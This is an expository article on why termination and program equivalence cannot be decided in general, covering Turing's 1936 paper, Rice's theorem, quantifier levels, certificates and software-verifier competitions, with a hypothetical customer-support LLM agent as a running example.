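# The limits of automatically verifying termination and equivalence for programs and learned agents

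## Programs, policies, agent loops and what verification asks

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove, rather than test, that a program behaves as its designers intend. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry note in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that chip designers use it routinely and that programmers have applied it widely to find bugs and security holes. Two central questions are whether a program always stops and whether it behaves as its specification requires. No algorithm can answer either question for every program, a limit that dates to Alan Turing's work of 1936, but people regularly answer both for particular programs. They now ask the same questions about AI agents, where it is less clear what counts as the program.

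A *program* is a finite sequence of instructions that determines what the computer does at each step for any input. Its *state* is everything the next step depends on, namely the contents of memory and the current place in the code. A run either halts by reaching a final state or goes on forever.

A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. In current systems it is often a neural network, such as a large language model (LLM). Papers on customer-service agents, such as *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also use the word for a company's rule book, which is a specification rather than a policy in this sense.

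A policy only picks actions. An *agent loop* is the program that carries them out by repeatedly calling a model, performing the action it chooses and feeding back the result. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. When the model requests a tool call, the program makes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message instead of another request, so the exit depends on the model's output and can come after hundreds of calls.

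Anthropic distinguishes agents in this sense from *workflows*, in which the path through the model and tool calls is written in the code in advance. A verifier can read the order of events in a workflow from its code. For an agent, it has to analyse the model or assume that the model might request anything. Either way, the whole system is still a program, and Kamath and colleagues model it as one. The program's state holds the model's latest input and output, the pending tool call, the latest tool result and any data the tools keep, and a few fixed rules define the transitions between states.

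### A support agent and its specification

Suppose a shop runs a support agent with four actions: *lookup* fetches the customer's order, *refund* pays money back, *reply* sends the customer an answer, and *escalate* hands the case to a person. There is also an event that the agent does not choose, *timeout*, which occurs when a tool fails to respond in time. The shop's specification has three rules:

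1. Every refund needs an earlier lookup.
2. The agent makes at most one refund.
3. The run ends with reply or escalate.

This is a *reference specification*, a program, state machine or logical formula that defines which behaviour is correct. Real specifications look similar but are more detailed. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) formalises an airline's refund rule as a formula over the agent's record of tool calls. For every refund call, there must be a reservation lookup with the same reservation number, and the refund amount must derive from the data that lookup returned. Rule 1 above is weaker because it fixes only the order of events, so an agent that looked up a stranger's order and then paid out an invented sum would satisfy it.

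An agent can follow all three rules without being useful, for example by escalating every case immediately. He and colleagues therefore score *conformance* (every rule holds) separately from *utility* (the customer's task got done). A verifier checks only conformance unless someone also writes utility into the specification.

### The two questions, stated exactly

Termination can mean that a program $P$ halts on one given input or that it halts on every input $x$, which is called *universal termination*. An agent loop's input includes the customer's opening message, later messages, tool results and timeouts, and the random draws usually used to generate a language model's text. To terminate universally, the loop must halt on all possible inputs, whatever the outcome of the draws. A loop that flips a fair coin after each pass and stops on heads halts with probability 1, but it does not terminate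 universally because an endless sequence of tails is possible.

A program $P$ is *equivalent* to a reference program $R$ if, for every input $x$, either both halt with the same result or neither halts. Equivalence is the right requirement when a programmer rewrites old code and wants its behaviour to stay the same. It is too strict for the support agent, whose specification permits both "lookup, reply" and "escalate" alone for the same complaint. The right requirement for the agent is *refinement*, a looser condition under which the specification must allow every behaviour of the implementation.

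Checking one run is easily confused with checking the agent. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines the verification task as deciding whether a plan, meaning a sequence of actions that the model has generated, satisfies a property. Anyone can check the plan "lookup, refund, reply" by reading it from left to right. But whether the agent will ever generate a bad plan depends on all its possible runs, and there may be infinitely many.

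### What a verifier receives and returns

In the standard arrangement, as Seshia and colleagues describe it, a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check, and returns yes or no. When the answer is no, it typically supplies a *counterexample*, a run that violates the property. Some tools also supply a proof when the answer is yes.

People forget that a verifier also needs a model of the environment as input. If the model of the shop's tools leaves out timeouts, a verifier can correctly return yes for an agent that pays twice whenever the payment tool is slow. The usual precaution is to let the modeled environment do more than the real one can, which keeps a yes trustworthy but causes false alarms. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for learned systems in open surroundings. They argue that for a car in rush-hour traffic, nobody may be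 able even to list the relevant variables, and that a model that permits everything would produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful.

They also find it hard to state the property to be verified, such as what a module that tells humans from other objects should satisfy. They advise specifying the behavior of the whole system instead of the learned component, for instance by requiring that the car keep a minimum distance from everything. The support agent's rules are of this kind, since they constrain its actions and not the network's internals.

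### Yes, no and "unknown"

Take a loop over whole numbers of any size:

```
while x ≠ 0:
    x := x − 2
```

From 6 it passes through 4 and 2 and stops at 0. From 7 it steps from 1 to −1 and never stops.

A *decision procedure* is an algorithm that always halts with a correct yes or no. For this loop, one such procedure answers yes if the starting value is even and not negative, and no otherwise. A *semi-decision procedure* halts with yes on every yes-case and may run forever on the others. Running the loop is an example. A practical tool might run the loop for at most 1,000 passes and answer "unknown" if it has not stopped by then.

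| Starting value | Decision procedure: test the number | Semi-decision procedure: run the loop | Tool with a limit of 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | yes, after 3 passes | yes |
| 7 | no | never answers | unknown |
| 2,000,000 | yes | yes, after 1,000,000 passes | unknown |

The limited tool is *sound* because it never certifies a program that lacks the property. It is not *complete*, which would require certifying every program that has the property, because it fails to certify the loop when it starts from 2,000,000. Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone, since a tool that always answers "unknown" is sound and a tool that certifies everything is complete. A verifier that is sound, complete and certain to halt amounts to a decision procedure, because any program it doesn't certify must lack the property. Running the loop falls short of this only because it may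 never halt, and the limited tool only because it is incomplete.

Tool builders nearly always make the second choice. In SV-COMP, the yearly competition for software verifiers, a tool receives a program and a specification and answers true, false or unknown. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* counts crashes and time-outs as unknown. The scoring makes a wrong answer much worse than an unknown. As Beyer and Strejček report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026), a correct proof earns 2 points and a correctly found violation earns 1, while a false alarm loses 16 and a wrong proof loses 32. In the 2026 results one tool, Infer, which the organisers ran without its developers' active support, scored −131,447 in a category where answering "unknown" to every task would have scored zero.

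### Certificates

A *certificate* is evidence for a verdict, in a form that a simple program can check. For example, the certificate "x is odd" proves that the loop above never stops when x starts at 7, which running the loop could not prove. The checker only has to confirm that 7 is odd, that subtracting 2 from an odd number leaves an odd number, and that no odd number equals 0.

With the condition changed to `while x > 0`, the program halts from every starting value. The certificate is x itself, because x falls by 2 on each pass and the loop continues only while x is above zero. A measure that falls at every step and cannot fall forever is called a *ranking function*.

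Checking either certificate is routine, but finding one is harder because the candidates include every formula anyone could write down, and the code may not indicate which one is right. If a small checker accepts a certificate, we need to trust only the checker, however complicated or unreliable the program that found the certificate was.

SV-COMP applies this idea by having verifiers submit certificates, called witnesses, which separate programs, called validators, check. A verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time per task. In 2026 the organisers cut the time for validating a proof of correctness from 15 minutes to 5. Beyer and Strejček explain that this was meant to push verifiers towards witnesses that are substantially easier to check than the original task. Few validators could yet handle the format for termination witnesses, so a claim that a program terminates earned points whenever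 it matched the expected answer, even if no validator had confirmed the witness.

### Code and behaviour

Some questions about a program concern only its text. How long is it? Does it mention the refund tool? Does it contain a step limit? A short scan answers each of these for any program whatever. A *semantic property*, by contrast, is a property of the function a program computes, not of how its code is written. One can tell the two apart by rewriting the program so that it computes the same function in different words. Its length may change. Whether it halts on every input will not. (For an agent, the function's output should include the list of actions taken, so that "at most one refund" also counts as semantic.)

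Step limits show how easily people confuse what code says with how it behaves. Anthropic's guide for agent developers, which Willison quotes in *Building effective agents*, describes stopping conditions such as a maximum number of iterations as common practice. A reviewer can confirm that a loop contains the line "if steps = 50, stop", but that line might never stop a run, because other code might reset the counter to zero or a tool call might hang at step 12. The structure of code can sometimes guarantee its behaviour. For example, a loop that counts to 50 always ends if its body always finishes and cannot change the counter, but someone still has to establish that the body behaves this way.

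### Safety and liveness

The support agent's rules differ in how a violation can be detected. If the agent issues a refund without first doing a lookup, the violation is visible immediately and nothing later in the run can undo it. Teaching material from RWTH Aachen calls such a beginning of a run a *bad prefix*. Its example is a drinks machine that must never release more drinks than it has received coins, so "pay, drink, drink" is a bad prefix. Under rule 2, the support agent's "lookup, refund, timeout, refund" is also a bad prefix.

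In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that halts repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a *safety* property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning whose continuations all violate it too. It is a *liveness* property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run that satisfies it. In symbols, $P$ is a liveness property when for every finite $\alpha$ there is an infinite $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta \in P$.

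Termination is a liveness property, so an observer who sees only the run so far can never conclude that it has been violated. However many times the agent has repeated "lookup, timeout", its next action could be "escalate", which would end the run properly. An observer who also has the code may be able to prove from it that the run will never end, as the odd-number argument showed.

Rule 3 combines a safety property, that the run never stops except with reply or escalate, with a liveness property, that it eventually stops. Alpern and Schneider split *total correctness* in the same way, into *partial correctness* (if the program halts, its result is right) and termination. They also note that the two parts need different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step, like "x is odd", while a liveness proof uses a measure that cannot decrease forever.

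"The run ends" is a liveness property. Adding a limit, as in "the run ends within 50 calls", makes it a safety property, because any prefix containing a fifty-first call is a bad prefix. The bounded requirement is harder to satisfy but much easier to enforce.

### Reduction

A *reduction* is a computable translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Suppose someone wants to know whether a program $P$ halts on the input 6, but only has a tool that determines whether an agent loop ever sends a reply. Without knowing whether $P$ halts, they can write a loop that runs $P$ on 6, discards the result and then sends a reply. The loop replies if and only if $P$ halts on 6, so the tool's answer about the loop is also the answer about $P$.

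A decision procedure for the reply question would therefore yield one for halting. If halting has none, the reply question has none either. Similar translations can extend a single impossibility proof to many other problems. The direction of translation is easy to get backwards. To show that a new problem is hard, we translate a problem already known to be hard into it. Translating the new problem into halting would show only that it is no harder than halting, so it could still be easy.

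## Why no algorithm decides termination for all programs

A reduction shows that a problem is undecidable by relying on another problem already known to be undecidable, so at least one problem needs a direct proof. The usual choice is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input.

### The program that does the opposite

Suppose a decision procedure for halting exists, and call it H. It takes the text of a program p and an input x, and returns yes if p halts on x and no if it does not. A program's text is only a string of characters, so it can serve as an input, even to the program itself. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the modern proof, which uses H as a subroutine of another program, q:

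```
q(p):
    if H(p, p) = yes: loop forever
    if H(p, p) = no:  halt
```

The program q uses H to check whether p halts when given p's own text, and then does the opposite. When q runs on its own text, H(q, q) must return yes or no. If it returns yes, q loops forever, so the answer is wrong. If it returns no, q halts, so the answer is wrong again. Therefore H cannot exist.

The argument needs four assumptions about H, and dropping any one of them blocks it:

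1. H accepts every program. If it accepted only some, q might not be among them.
2. H always answers. Otherwise it could run forever on (q, q). Then q would also run forever, waiting for the result, and H would have returned nothing false.
3. H is always right. A procedure that sometimes errs can err about q.
4. Other programs can run H as a subroutine. For this H has to be a program, and not merely a well-defined function.

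The last assumption caused a dispute in *The Computer Journal* in 1965, which the computing-history blogger egdaylight recounts. Christopher Strachey published a few-line version of the proof and concluded that the halting function cannot exist. H. G. ApSimon replied that it exists by definition, because every program either stops or does not, whether or not anyone knows which. He argued that the contradiction shows only that either the function does not exist or Strachey's self-defeating routine is not a program. ApSimon was right that the function exists, but no program computes it.

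The essay *the Halting Problem* also challenges this assumption, arguing that the contradiction arises only when H is written in the same language as the programs it analyses, so a decider in a different language might avoid it. This doesn't help for ordinary programming languages, because each can simulate the others. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) describes a universal machine, which takes a description of any other machine and computes whatever that machine computes. If H were written in a second language, someone could write an interpreter for that language in the first one, and q could then call H through the interpreter. H would avoid the contradiction only if its language could compute things that no known computer can.

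Even without the proof, H looks implausibly powerful. Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, points out that it would make many mathematical conjectures trivial to settle. For Fermat's last theorem, for instance, one would write a program that searches for positive whole numbers $x, y, z$ and $n > 2$ with $x^n + y^n = z^n$, and use H to check whether it halts.

Halting is hard to decide because no general procedure can recognise all the runs that go on forever without repeating, such as a fruitless search through ever larger numbers. We can recognise a repeating loop when it occurs, as Hamkins and Nenu note. The theorem needs unlimited memory because, with limited memory, a program with no outside input must eventually halt or repeat a state. If it has $n$ bits of memory, it has at most $2^n$ states, so if it is still running after $2^n$ steps, it has repeated a state and will never halt.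 Halting is therefore decidable for any fixed amount of memory, but one kilobyte already allows about $10^{2466}$ states, which makes this procedure useless in practice.

### What Turing proved in 1936

Turing's paper contains neither the program q nor the word "halt". His machines compute real numbers by printing binary digits, ideally forever. He calls a machine *circle-free* if it prints infinitely many digits and *circular* if it prints only finitely many. In Lucas's (2021) examples from *The origins of the halting problem*, a program that prints 0 forever is circle-free, while a program that stops at once and one that prints a single 0 and then idles forever are both circular. A circular machine may therefore halt or run forever.

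Turing showed that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine is circle-free, meaning that it prints infinitely many digits. If some tester could, we could build a machine M that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, treats each as the code of a possible machine, and uses the tester to pick out the circle-free ones. When M finds the $R$-th circle-free machine, it computes that machine's first $R$ digits and prints the $R$-th. Every test and every computation ends, so M is itself circle-free.

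Eventually M reaches its own code. If the tester labels M circular, the label is wrong. If the tester labels M circle-free, M must find its own $R$-th digit by simulating itself up to the point where it finds that digit, which it never reaches. M then prints only finitely many digits, so this label is wrong too. Turing knew a shorter proof that flips digits instead of copying them, but he worried it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

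Turing derived from this result that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. That problem is very close to the halting problem, because we can rewrite any program to print a special symbol just before it stops, or to stop as soon as it prints one. Hamkins and Nenu trace the self-referential argument about stopping to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They conclude that Turing "essentially proved" that the halting problem is undecidable, though his paper contains neither the statement of this theorem nor its familiar proof.

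### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that halting is typical of the properties of what programs compute in being undecidable. He stated his theorem for the sets of numbers that programs can list, but the usual modern version concerns the functions they compute, which have no value on inputs where the program runs forever. Let $P$ be a property of these functions. If some program computes a function with $P$ and another computes a function without it, then no algorithm decides, for every program, whether the function it computes has $P$.

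The proof is a reduction from halting. Let E be a program that loops forever on every input, and assume that its function lacks $P$. (If it has $P$, use "not $P$" instead, since a decider for one is also a decider for the other.) Pick any program Y whose function has $P$. To find out whether a program M halts on an input x, write a new program:

```
N(w):
    run M on x and discard the result
    run Y on w and return its result
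```

If M halts on x, then N computes the same function as Y, so its function has $P$. If M does not halt on x, then N never gets past its first line on any input w, so its function is the same as E's and lacks $P$. Running a decider for $P$ on the text of N would therefore decide whether M halts on x.

Rice instead showed that if at least one program's set has a given property, and an algorithm can list every program whose set has it, then the set of all non-negative integers must have it too. An algorithm that decided a nontrivial property would let us list both the programs whose sets have the property and those whose sets lack it. The set of all non-negative integers would then have to both have the property and lack it, which is impossible.

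The theorem covers, for example, the property "never outputs the string APPROVED". This property is undecidable because some programs have it, others don't, and it depends only on the function a program computes. E has the property, so we apply the proof to its negation. Y is a program that outputs APPROVED, and N outputs APPROVED exactly when M halts on x.

"Has under 100 lines" falls outside the theorem because it is not a semantic property, and we can decide it by counting the lines. "Halts within 1,000 steps" also falls outside, since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. For one input, we can decide it by running the program for 1,000 steps and checking whether it has halted. The question is also decidable for all inputs, even though there are infinitely many, because a Turing machine can read at most 1,000 symbols in 1,000 steps, so it is enough to try every input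 of up to 1,000 symbols. There are more than $2^{1000}$ such inputs, so a decidable question can still be impractical to answer.

Some properties that Rice's theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable. For example, whether a program ever executes its last line depends on its code and not just on the function it computes. But we can put any computation before that line, and the program will reach the line only if the computation halts.

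Some questions remain undecidable even if we consider only programs that always halt. Take a program that, on input t, runs M on x for t steps and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program halts on every t, but to know whether it ever returns 1, we would have to know whether M halts on x. Rice extended his theorem about sets of outputs to programs that always halt, and even to the *primitive recursive* functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of passes it fixes before they start. Other questions become decidable. Whether a program returns 5 on input 3 is undecidable in general, but if we know that the program halts, we can just run it.

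### Degrees of undecidability

Undecidable problems differ in how much a search can establish. Write $T(p,x,t)$ for "program $p$, started on input $x$, has halted within $t$ steps", which anyone can check by running $p$ for $t$ steps. Then $p$ halts on $x$ if and only if

$$\exists t\; T(p,x,t).$$

Logicians call a statement $\Sigma_1$ (Sigma-1) if it has this form, "there is a $t$ such that" followed by something checkable. If such a statement is true, we can confirm it by trying $t = 0, 1, 2$ and so on. The statement that $p$ never halts on $x$ has the form $\forall t\; \neg T(p,x,t)$, which is $\Pi_1$ (Pi-1). No search can confirm every true statement of that kind. If one could, we could decide halting by running the search alongside $p$, since one of the two would eventually finish.

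Universal termination needs two quantifiers:

$$\forall x\, \exists t\; T(p,x,t).$$

This form is $\Pi_2$ (Pi-2), and for universal termination, no search can confirm every yes answer or every no answer. For the yes answers, we can build a program that, on input t, runs M on x for t steps, then loops forever if M has halted and halts if it hasn't. This program halts on every input exactly when M never halts on x, so a search that could confirm universal termination could also confirm non-halting.

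It is simpler to show that no search can confirm every case where a program fails to halt on some input. For any program M and input x, we can write a program that ignores its own input, runs M on x and then halts. This program fails to halt on some input exactly when M never halts on x, so a search that could confirm all such failures could again confirm non-halting, which is impossible.

| Question about a program $p$ | Quantifier form | Can search confirm every yes? | Can search confirm every no? |
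|---|---|---|---|
| Does it halt on the input $x$? | $\exists t\; T(p,x,t)$ | yes | no |
| Does it never output APPROVED, on any input? | $\forall x\, \forall t\; \neg A(p,x,t)$ | no | yes |
| Does it halt on every input? | $\forall x\, \exists t\; T(p,x,t)$ | no | no |

Here $A(p,x,t)$ means that $p$ outputs APPROVED on $x$ within $t$ steps. The APPROVED rule is a safety property, so a search through all pairs of $x$ and $t$ will find any violation. Universal termination is a liveness property, which no finite run can violate. Equivalence of two programs is at the same level of the arithmetical hierarchy as universal termination.

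Universal termination is also *complete* for $\Pi_2$, which means that every question of the form "for every $n$, is there a $k$ such that some checkable condition holds?" reduces to it. The reduction produces a program that, on input $n$, tries $k = 0, 1, 2$ and so on until the condition holds. For example, a short program can search for a pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) above a given $n$. It halts on every input if and only if there are infinitely many such pairs, which nobody has proved or refuted. Hamkins and Nenu use the same construction, with printed digits in place of inputs, to show that Turing's circle-free problem is also complete for $\Pi_2$.

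$\Pi_2$-complete problems are strictly harder than halting. They would remain undecidable even with a device that answered every halting question correctly. Turing's central theorem rules out a decider for one of these harder problems, whether a machine is circle-free, so it is weaker than the halting theorem. No ordinary reduction leads from the circle-free problem to the printing problem, so Turing had to use his supposed printing decider twice, first building it into a program and then applying it to that program. In effect, he showed that if "there exists" questions were decidable, then questions with "for all" in front of them would be too, and so would questions with any longer chain of quantifiers.

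### Programs that never halt and have no proof of it

Mathematicians can prove that particular programs run forever, but no single sound proof system can prove this for every program that does, just as no algorithm can decide termination for every program. A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules, strict enough that a program can check whether a given text is a valid proof. It is sound if everything it proves is true.

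Since a program can check proofs, it can also list them all by going through every possible text in order of length and keeping the valid proofs. Turing used a machine of this kind, which lists every provable formula. Suppose a sound proof system had a proof of non-halting for every program p that never halts on an input x. We could then decide whether any p halts on any x by running p on x and listing proofs at the same time, until either p halted or we found a proof that it never does. Since no algorithm decides halting, every sound system must lack such a proof for some program that never halts.

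We can write down such a program:

```
d(p):
    list all proofs in turn
    halt on finding one that p never halts on input p
```

When d runs on its own text, it searches for a proof in the system that d never halts on that input, and halts if it finds one. If such a proof existed, d would find it and halt, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no such proof, so d runs forever on its own text and the system cannot prove it. This is a version of the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

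We could prove that d never halts on d, although the system cannot, because we assumed that the system is sound. If the system could prove its own soundness, it could repeat our argument and produce the proof that we showed it lacks. We can add soundness as a new axiom, and the larger system then proves that d never halts on d, but it has a program of its own that it cannot handle, as every such system does. Any given program can still be handled by some system.

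When a program does halt on a given input, there is always a proof that it does. As Hamkins and Nenu explain for a program that prints a 0, the run up to that point is finite, so writing it out step by step gives a proof. But no sound proof system can prove termination for every program that halts on all inputs, because listing proofs is a form of search, and no search confirms all such programs. The same limit applies to termination certificates, whatever their format. If the checker always halts and never accepts a false certificate, some program that halts on all inputs has no certificate that the checker will accept.

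### What the theorems leave open

Turing and Rice ruled out any single method that works for every program, but not methods for narrower cases. Turing remarks in a footnote that it is often possible to show that certain classes of machines are circle-free, and Rice expects "special methods for particular functions". Termination of a single program on a single input is always decidable, because either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct decision procedure, though we may not know which. Likewise, a correct table of answers exists for any finite collection of programs.

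Tools that may answer "unknown" give up completeness, and the argument with q shows where they fall short. Let S be a sound tool that always halts and answers "halts", "loops" or "unknown". We can write a program that takes p, runs S on p with p's own text as the input, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and halts otherwise. When this program runs on its own text, both "halts" and "loops" would be false answers, so S must answer "unknown", and the program then halts. If S is sound, we therefore know that the program halts, but S cannot report it. Developers can patch S to recognise this program, but the same construction then produces another program that the patched tool cannot decide. The theorem does not establish how often this happens with ordinary programs, so that has to be measured.

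Another option is to restrict the language, so that the decider no longer has to handle every program. Some languages allow only programs that always halt, but they also exclude some programs that always halt. Suppose a compiler can recognise the valid programs of such a language, and list those that turn one number into another as $f_1, f_2, f_3$ and so on. The function $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ is computable and has a value for every $n$, but it differs from each $f_n$ at the input $n$, so no program in the language computes it. Since $g$ is little more than an interpreter for the language with 1 added at the end, the language cannot express its own interpreter, though this matters little for many tasks.

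Finally, a programmer can write a program together with a proof that it terminates. The halting theorem concerns a decider that receives an arbitrary program with no explanation of why it would halt. The programmer usually has a reason to expect the program to stop, such as a ranking function, and can supply it as a certificate. A team that accepts only certified programs will reject some that would have terminated, but programmers can often rewrite these in a form whose termination is easier to prove.

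## What program equivalence means and why it is undecidable

A programmer who rewrites a program to make its termination easier to prove also needs to know that the new version does the same job as the old one. "The same job" has several meanings, and two programs can be equivalent under one but not another.

### Senses of equivalence

In the strictest sense, two programs are equivalent if their text is identical. A computer can check this by comparing two files character by character, but this check treats `return x + x` and `return 2 * x` as different, although both always return the same number.

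Those two programs compute the same function, so they are equivalent in the usual sense, which requires that on each input both return the same result or neither halts. Speed doesn't matter, so a program that sorts a list in a second is equivalent to one that takes a year.

Sometimes two programs need to be equivalent only on certain inputs. The loops `while x ≠ 0: x := x − 2` and `while x > 0: x := x − 2` both end with x at 0 if x starts as an even, non-negative number. If x starts at 7, the loop with ≠ never halts, while the loop with > stops at −1. A programmer can safely swap one for the other in code that supplies only even, non-negative numbers, but someone has to establish that the code does so.

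A looser requirement is that two programs return the same result whenever both halt. The two loops meet it on every whole number, because the loop with ≠ halts only where the results match. But any program also meets it when paired with E, the program that loops forever on every input, because E never returns a result. This kind of agreement is therefore not transitive. `return 0` agrees with E, and E agrees with `return 1`, but `return 0` and `return 1` disagree.

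Final results also leave out what a program does along the way. Suppose one version of the shop's support agent looks up the order and then pays the refund, while another pays first and looks up the order afterwards. Both send the customer the same final message, but the second version breaks the shop's rule that every refund needs an earlier lookup. A *trace* is the sequence of actions that an outside observer can see during a run, and two programs are *trace equivalent* if they have the same set of possible traces. The two versions of the agent are not trace equivalent, because they perform the lookup and the payment in different orders.

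Trace equivalence can miss a difference in who makes a choice. For example, a shop might have two machines that handle returned goods. The first accepts an order number and then lets the customer press either "refund" or "exchange". The second tosses a coin as it accepts the number, and the result determines which one of the two buttons works. Both machines can produce "number, refund" and "number, exchange", so their traces are the same. But a customer who wants a refund always gets it from the first machine and gets stuck half the time at the second.

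*Bisimulation* detects this. A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two systems. From any two states it links, each system can match any action the other takes, and the states they reach are also linked. Two systems are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation links their starting states. Our machines are not bisimilar because, once the coin machine has accepted a number and enabled only "refund", the open machine can still do "exchange", which the coin machine cannot match.

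Programs that print forever also need a definition of equivalence based on what they print, because a program that prints only 0s and one that prints only 1s both fail to halt. *Automatic Sequences and Zip-Specifications* (Grabmayer, Endrullis and colleagues, 2012) uses bisimulation to prove that two infinite sequences are equal. In the simplest version, a bisimulation is a relation in which linked sequences begin with the same symbol and what remains after removing that symbol is also linked. For example, interleaving endless 0s with endless 1s gives the same sequence as the definition "0, then 1, then the whole sequence again". Two links are enough to certify that all of their infinitely many symbols match, one between the versions that start with 0 and one between the versions that start with 1, because removing the first symbol from both sequences in either pair gives the other pair.

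Even for infinite sequences, the right sense of equivalence depends on the purpose. In *On the Complexity of Equivalence of Specifications of Infinite Objects*, Endrullis, Hendriks and Bakhshi (2012) define two infinite lists using a function g defined only by g(n) = g(n), so evaluating it never ends. The first list is 0, g(0), 1, g(0), 2, g(0) and so on, and the second is 0, g(0), 1, g(1), 2, g(2) and so on. No program can tell the lists apart by reading them, because it hangs on any entry that uses g. The lists differ as systems of equations, because every function satisfies g(n) = g(n), including functions for which g(0) and g(1) are different numbers.

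Exact equality is often too strict for numerical programs. The expressions `(a + b) + c` and `a + (b + c)` are equal in exact arithmetic, but in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic they give 0.6000000000000001 and 0.6 when a, b and c are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These results agree within a tolerance of one billionth. With $10^{16}$, $-10^{16}$ and 1, however, rounding makes the results 1 and 0, so a tolerance is of little use without a stated range of inputs.

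Two randomized programs are equal in distribution if their outputs have the same probability distribution. For example, let `coin` be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then `return coin` and `return 1 − coin` are equal in distribution, since both return each value half the time. But they return opposite values on any particular toss, so they are not equivalent if we treat the toss as an input. Approximate equality in distribution limits the largest gap between the two programs' probabilities for any set of outcomes. For a fair coin and one that lands heads 50.1% of the time, the gap is 0.001.

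### From halting to equivalence

To reduce halting to equivalence in the usual sense, let Z be the program `return 0` and use it as Y in the proof of Rice's theorem. For any program M and input x, the program N runs M on x, discards the result and returns 0. If M halts on x, N is equivalent to Z. Otherwise N never returns, so it is not equivalent to Z. A decision procedure for equivalence would therefore decide halting.

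N matches Z on every input or on none, so the looser senses don't make the problem decidable. Comparing the programs on a single input still amounts to asking whether M halts on x, and so does allowing a numerical tolerance or comparing distributions. For interacting programs, *The SL synchronous language, revisited* uses a similar construction, in which a program eventually emits a certain signal if and only if a given machine halts. (Agreement whenever both halt needs a different pair. Z and a version of N that returns 1 agree in this sense exactly when M never halts on x.)

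Equivalence remains undecidable even if one of the two programs is fixed in advance, however simple it is, as long as the other can be any program. For any reference program R, "computes the same function as R" is a property that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

No search can confirm every equivalence or find every difference. N is equivalent to E exactly when M never halts on x, so a search that confirmed every equivalence would also confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible. N also differs from Z exactly when M never halts on x, so no search can find every difference either. The University of Washington's *Lecture 13* makes the same two comparisons, using machines that reject every input and machines that accept every input.

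We can express equivalence with quantifiers. Let $A(p,q,x,t,s)$ mean "if either program has halted on $x$ within $t$ steps, the other halts on $x$ within $s$ steps with the same result". Then $p$ and $q$ are equivalent if and only if

$$\forall x\,\forall t\,\exists s\; A(p,q,x,t,s).$$

This is a $\Pi_2$ statement. The problem is also $\Pi_2$-complete, because universal termination reduces to it. Given any program $p$, we can write a program that runs $p$ on its input, discards the result and returns 0. The new program is equivalent to Z if and only if $p$ halts on every input. Comparing programs with `return 0` is thus as hard as comparing arbitrary pairs. *Complexity of Fractran and Productivity* (2009) makes the same argument for infinite sequences, using specifications that can produce only one distinct symbol. Such a specification equals the constant sequence exactly when it never gets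 stuck.

Other senses of equivalence can be much harder to decide. Endrullis and colleagues show that several forms of observational equivalence, in which no surrounding program can tell two expressions apart, are also $\Pi_2$-complete. But if two sequences count as equal only when they are equal in every model of their defining equations, no finite chain of quantifiers over numbers can express the question. Finding a program that meets a specification is also harder than checking a given one. *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete* (2024) shows that finding one would be only semi-decidable even with a device that correctly answered every question of the form "does this program always halt and satisfy this safety property?" We could use the device to test candidate programs until one passed, but if none existed the search might never end.

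A tester can try more and more inputs, running two arbitrary programs for more steps on each, and will eventually find any input on which both halt with different results. But if one program has halted on an input and the other is still running, the tester may never learn whether the second will halt.

### Programs that always halt

If we know that both programs always halt, the tester no longer has this problem. Equivalence is still undecidable, however, by the same construction that keeps other questions about always-halting programs undecidable. Let F be the program that runs M, with its input built in, for n steps and reports whether M has halted. It computes

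$$f(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M \text{ halts within } n \text{ steps} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

F always halts, and it is equivalent to Z if and only if M runs forever. A procedure that could decide whether the two are equivalent would therefore decide halting.

Two programs $p$ and $q$ that always halt are equivalent exactly when $\forall x\; p(x) = q(x)$. We can check the equation for any one $x$ by running both programs, so this is a $\Pi_1$ statement. Deciding equivalence for such programs is $\Pi_1$-complete because the construction of F reduces non-halting to it. Testing inputs in turn will find any difference between the two programs, but no search can confirm every equivalence.

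Two programs may agree on a great many inputs before they differ. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n above 1, the numbers from 1 to n with an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) never outnumber those with an odd number. A program can check this for any n by factoring and counting, then return 1 if the conjecture fails at n and 0 if it holds. For inputs above 1, this program gives the same output as `return 0` until n reaches 906,150,257.

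No algorithm can compute, from the code of two always-halting programs, how many tests would be enough to determine whether they are equivalent. If one could, we could decide equivalence by running that many tests.

Analysing the code instead of testing doesn't get around this. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) restates a theorem about the class of all programs that halt on every input. If an algorithm can decide a property of these programs' functions from the code, then an algorithm can also decide it by running the program on inputs of its choice. So no algorithm can decide from the code whether such a program always returns 0, because after any finite number of tests that return 0, an untested input might still return 1.

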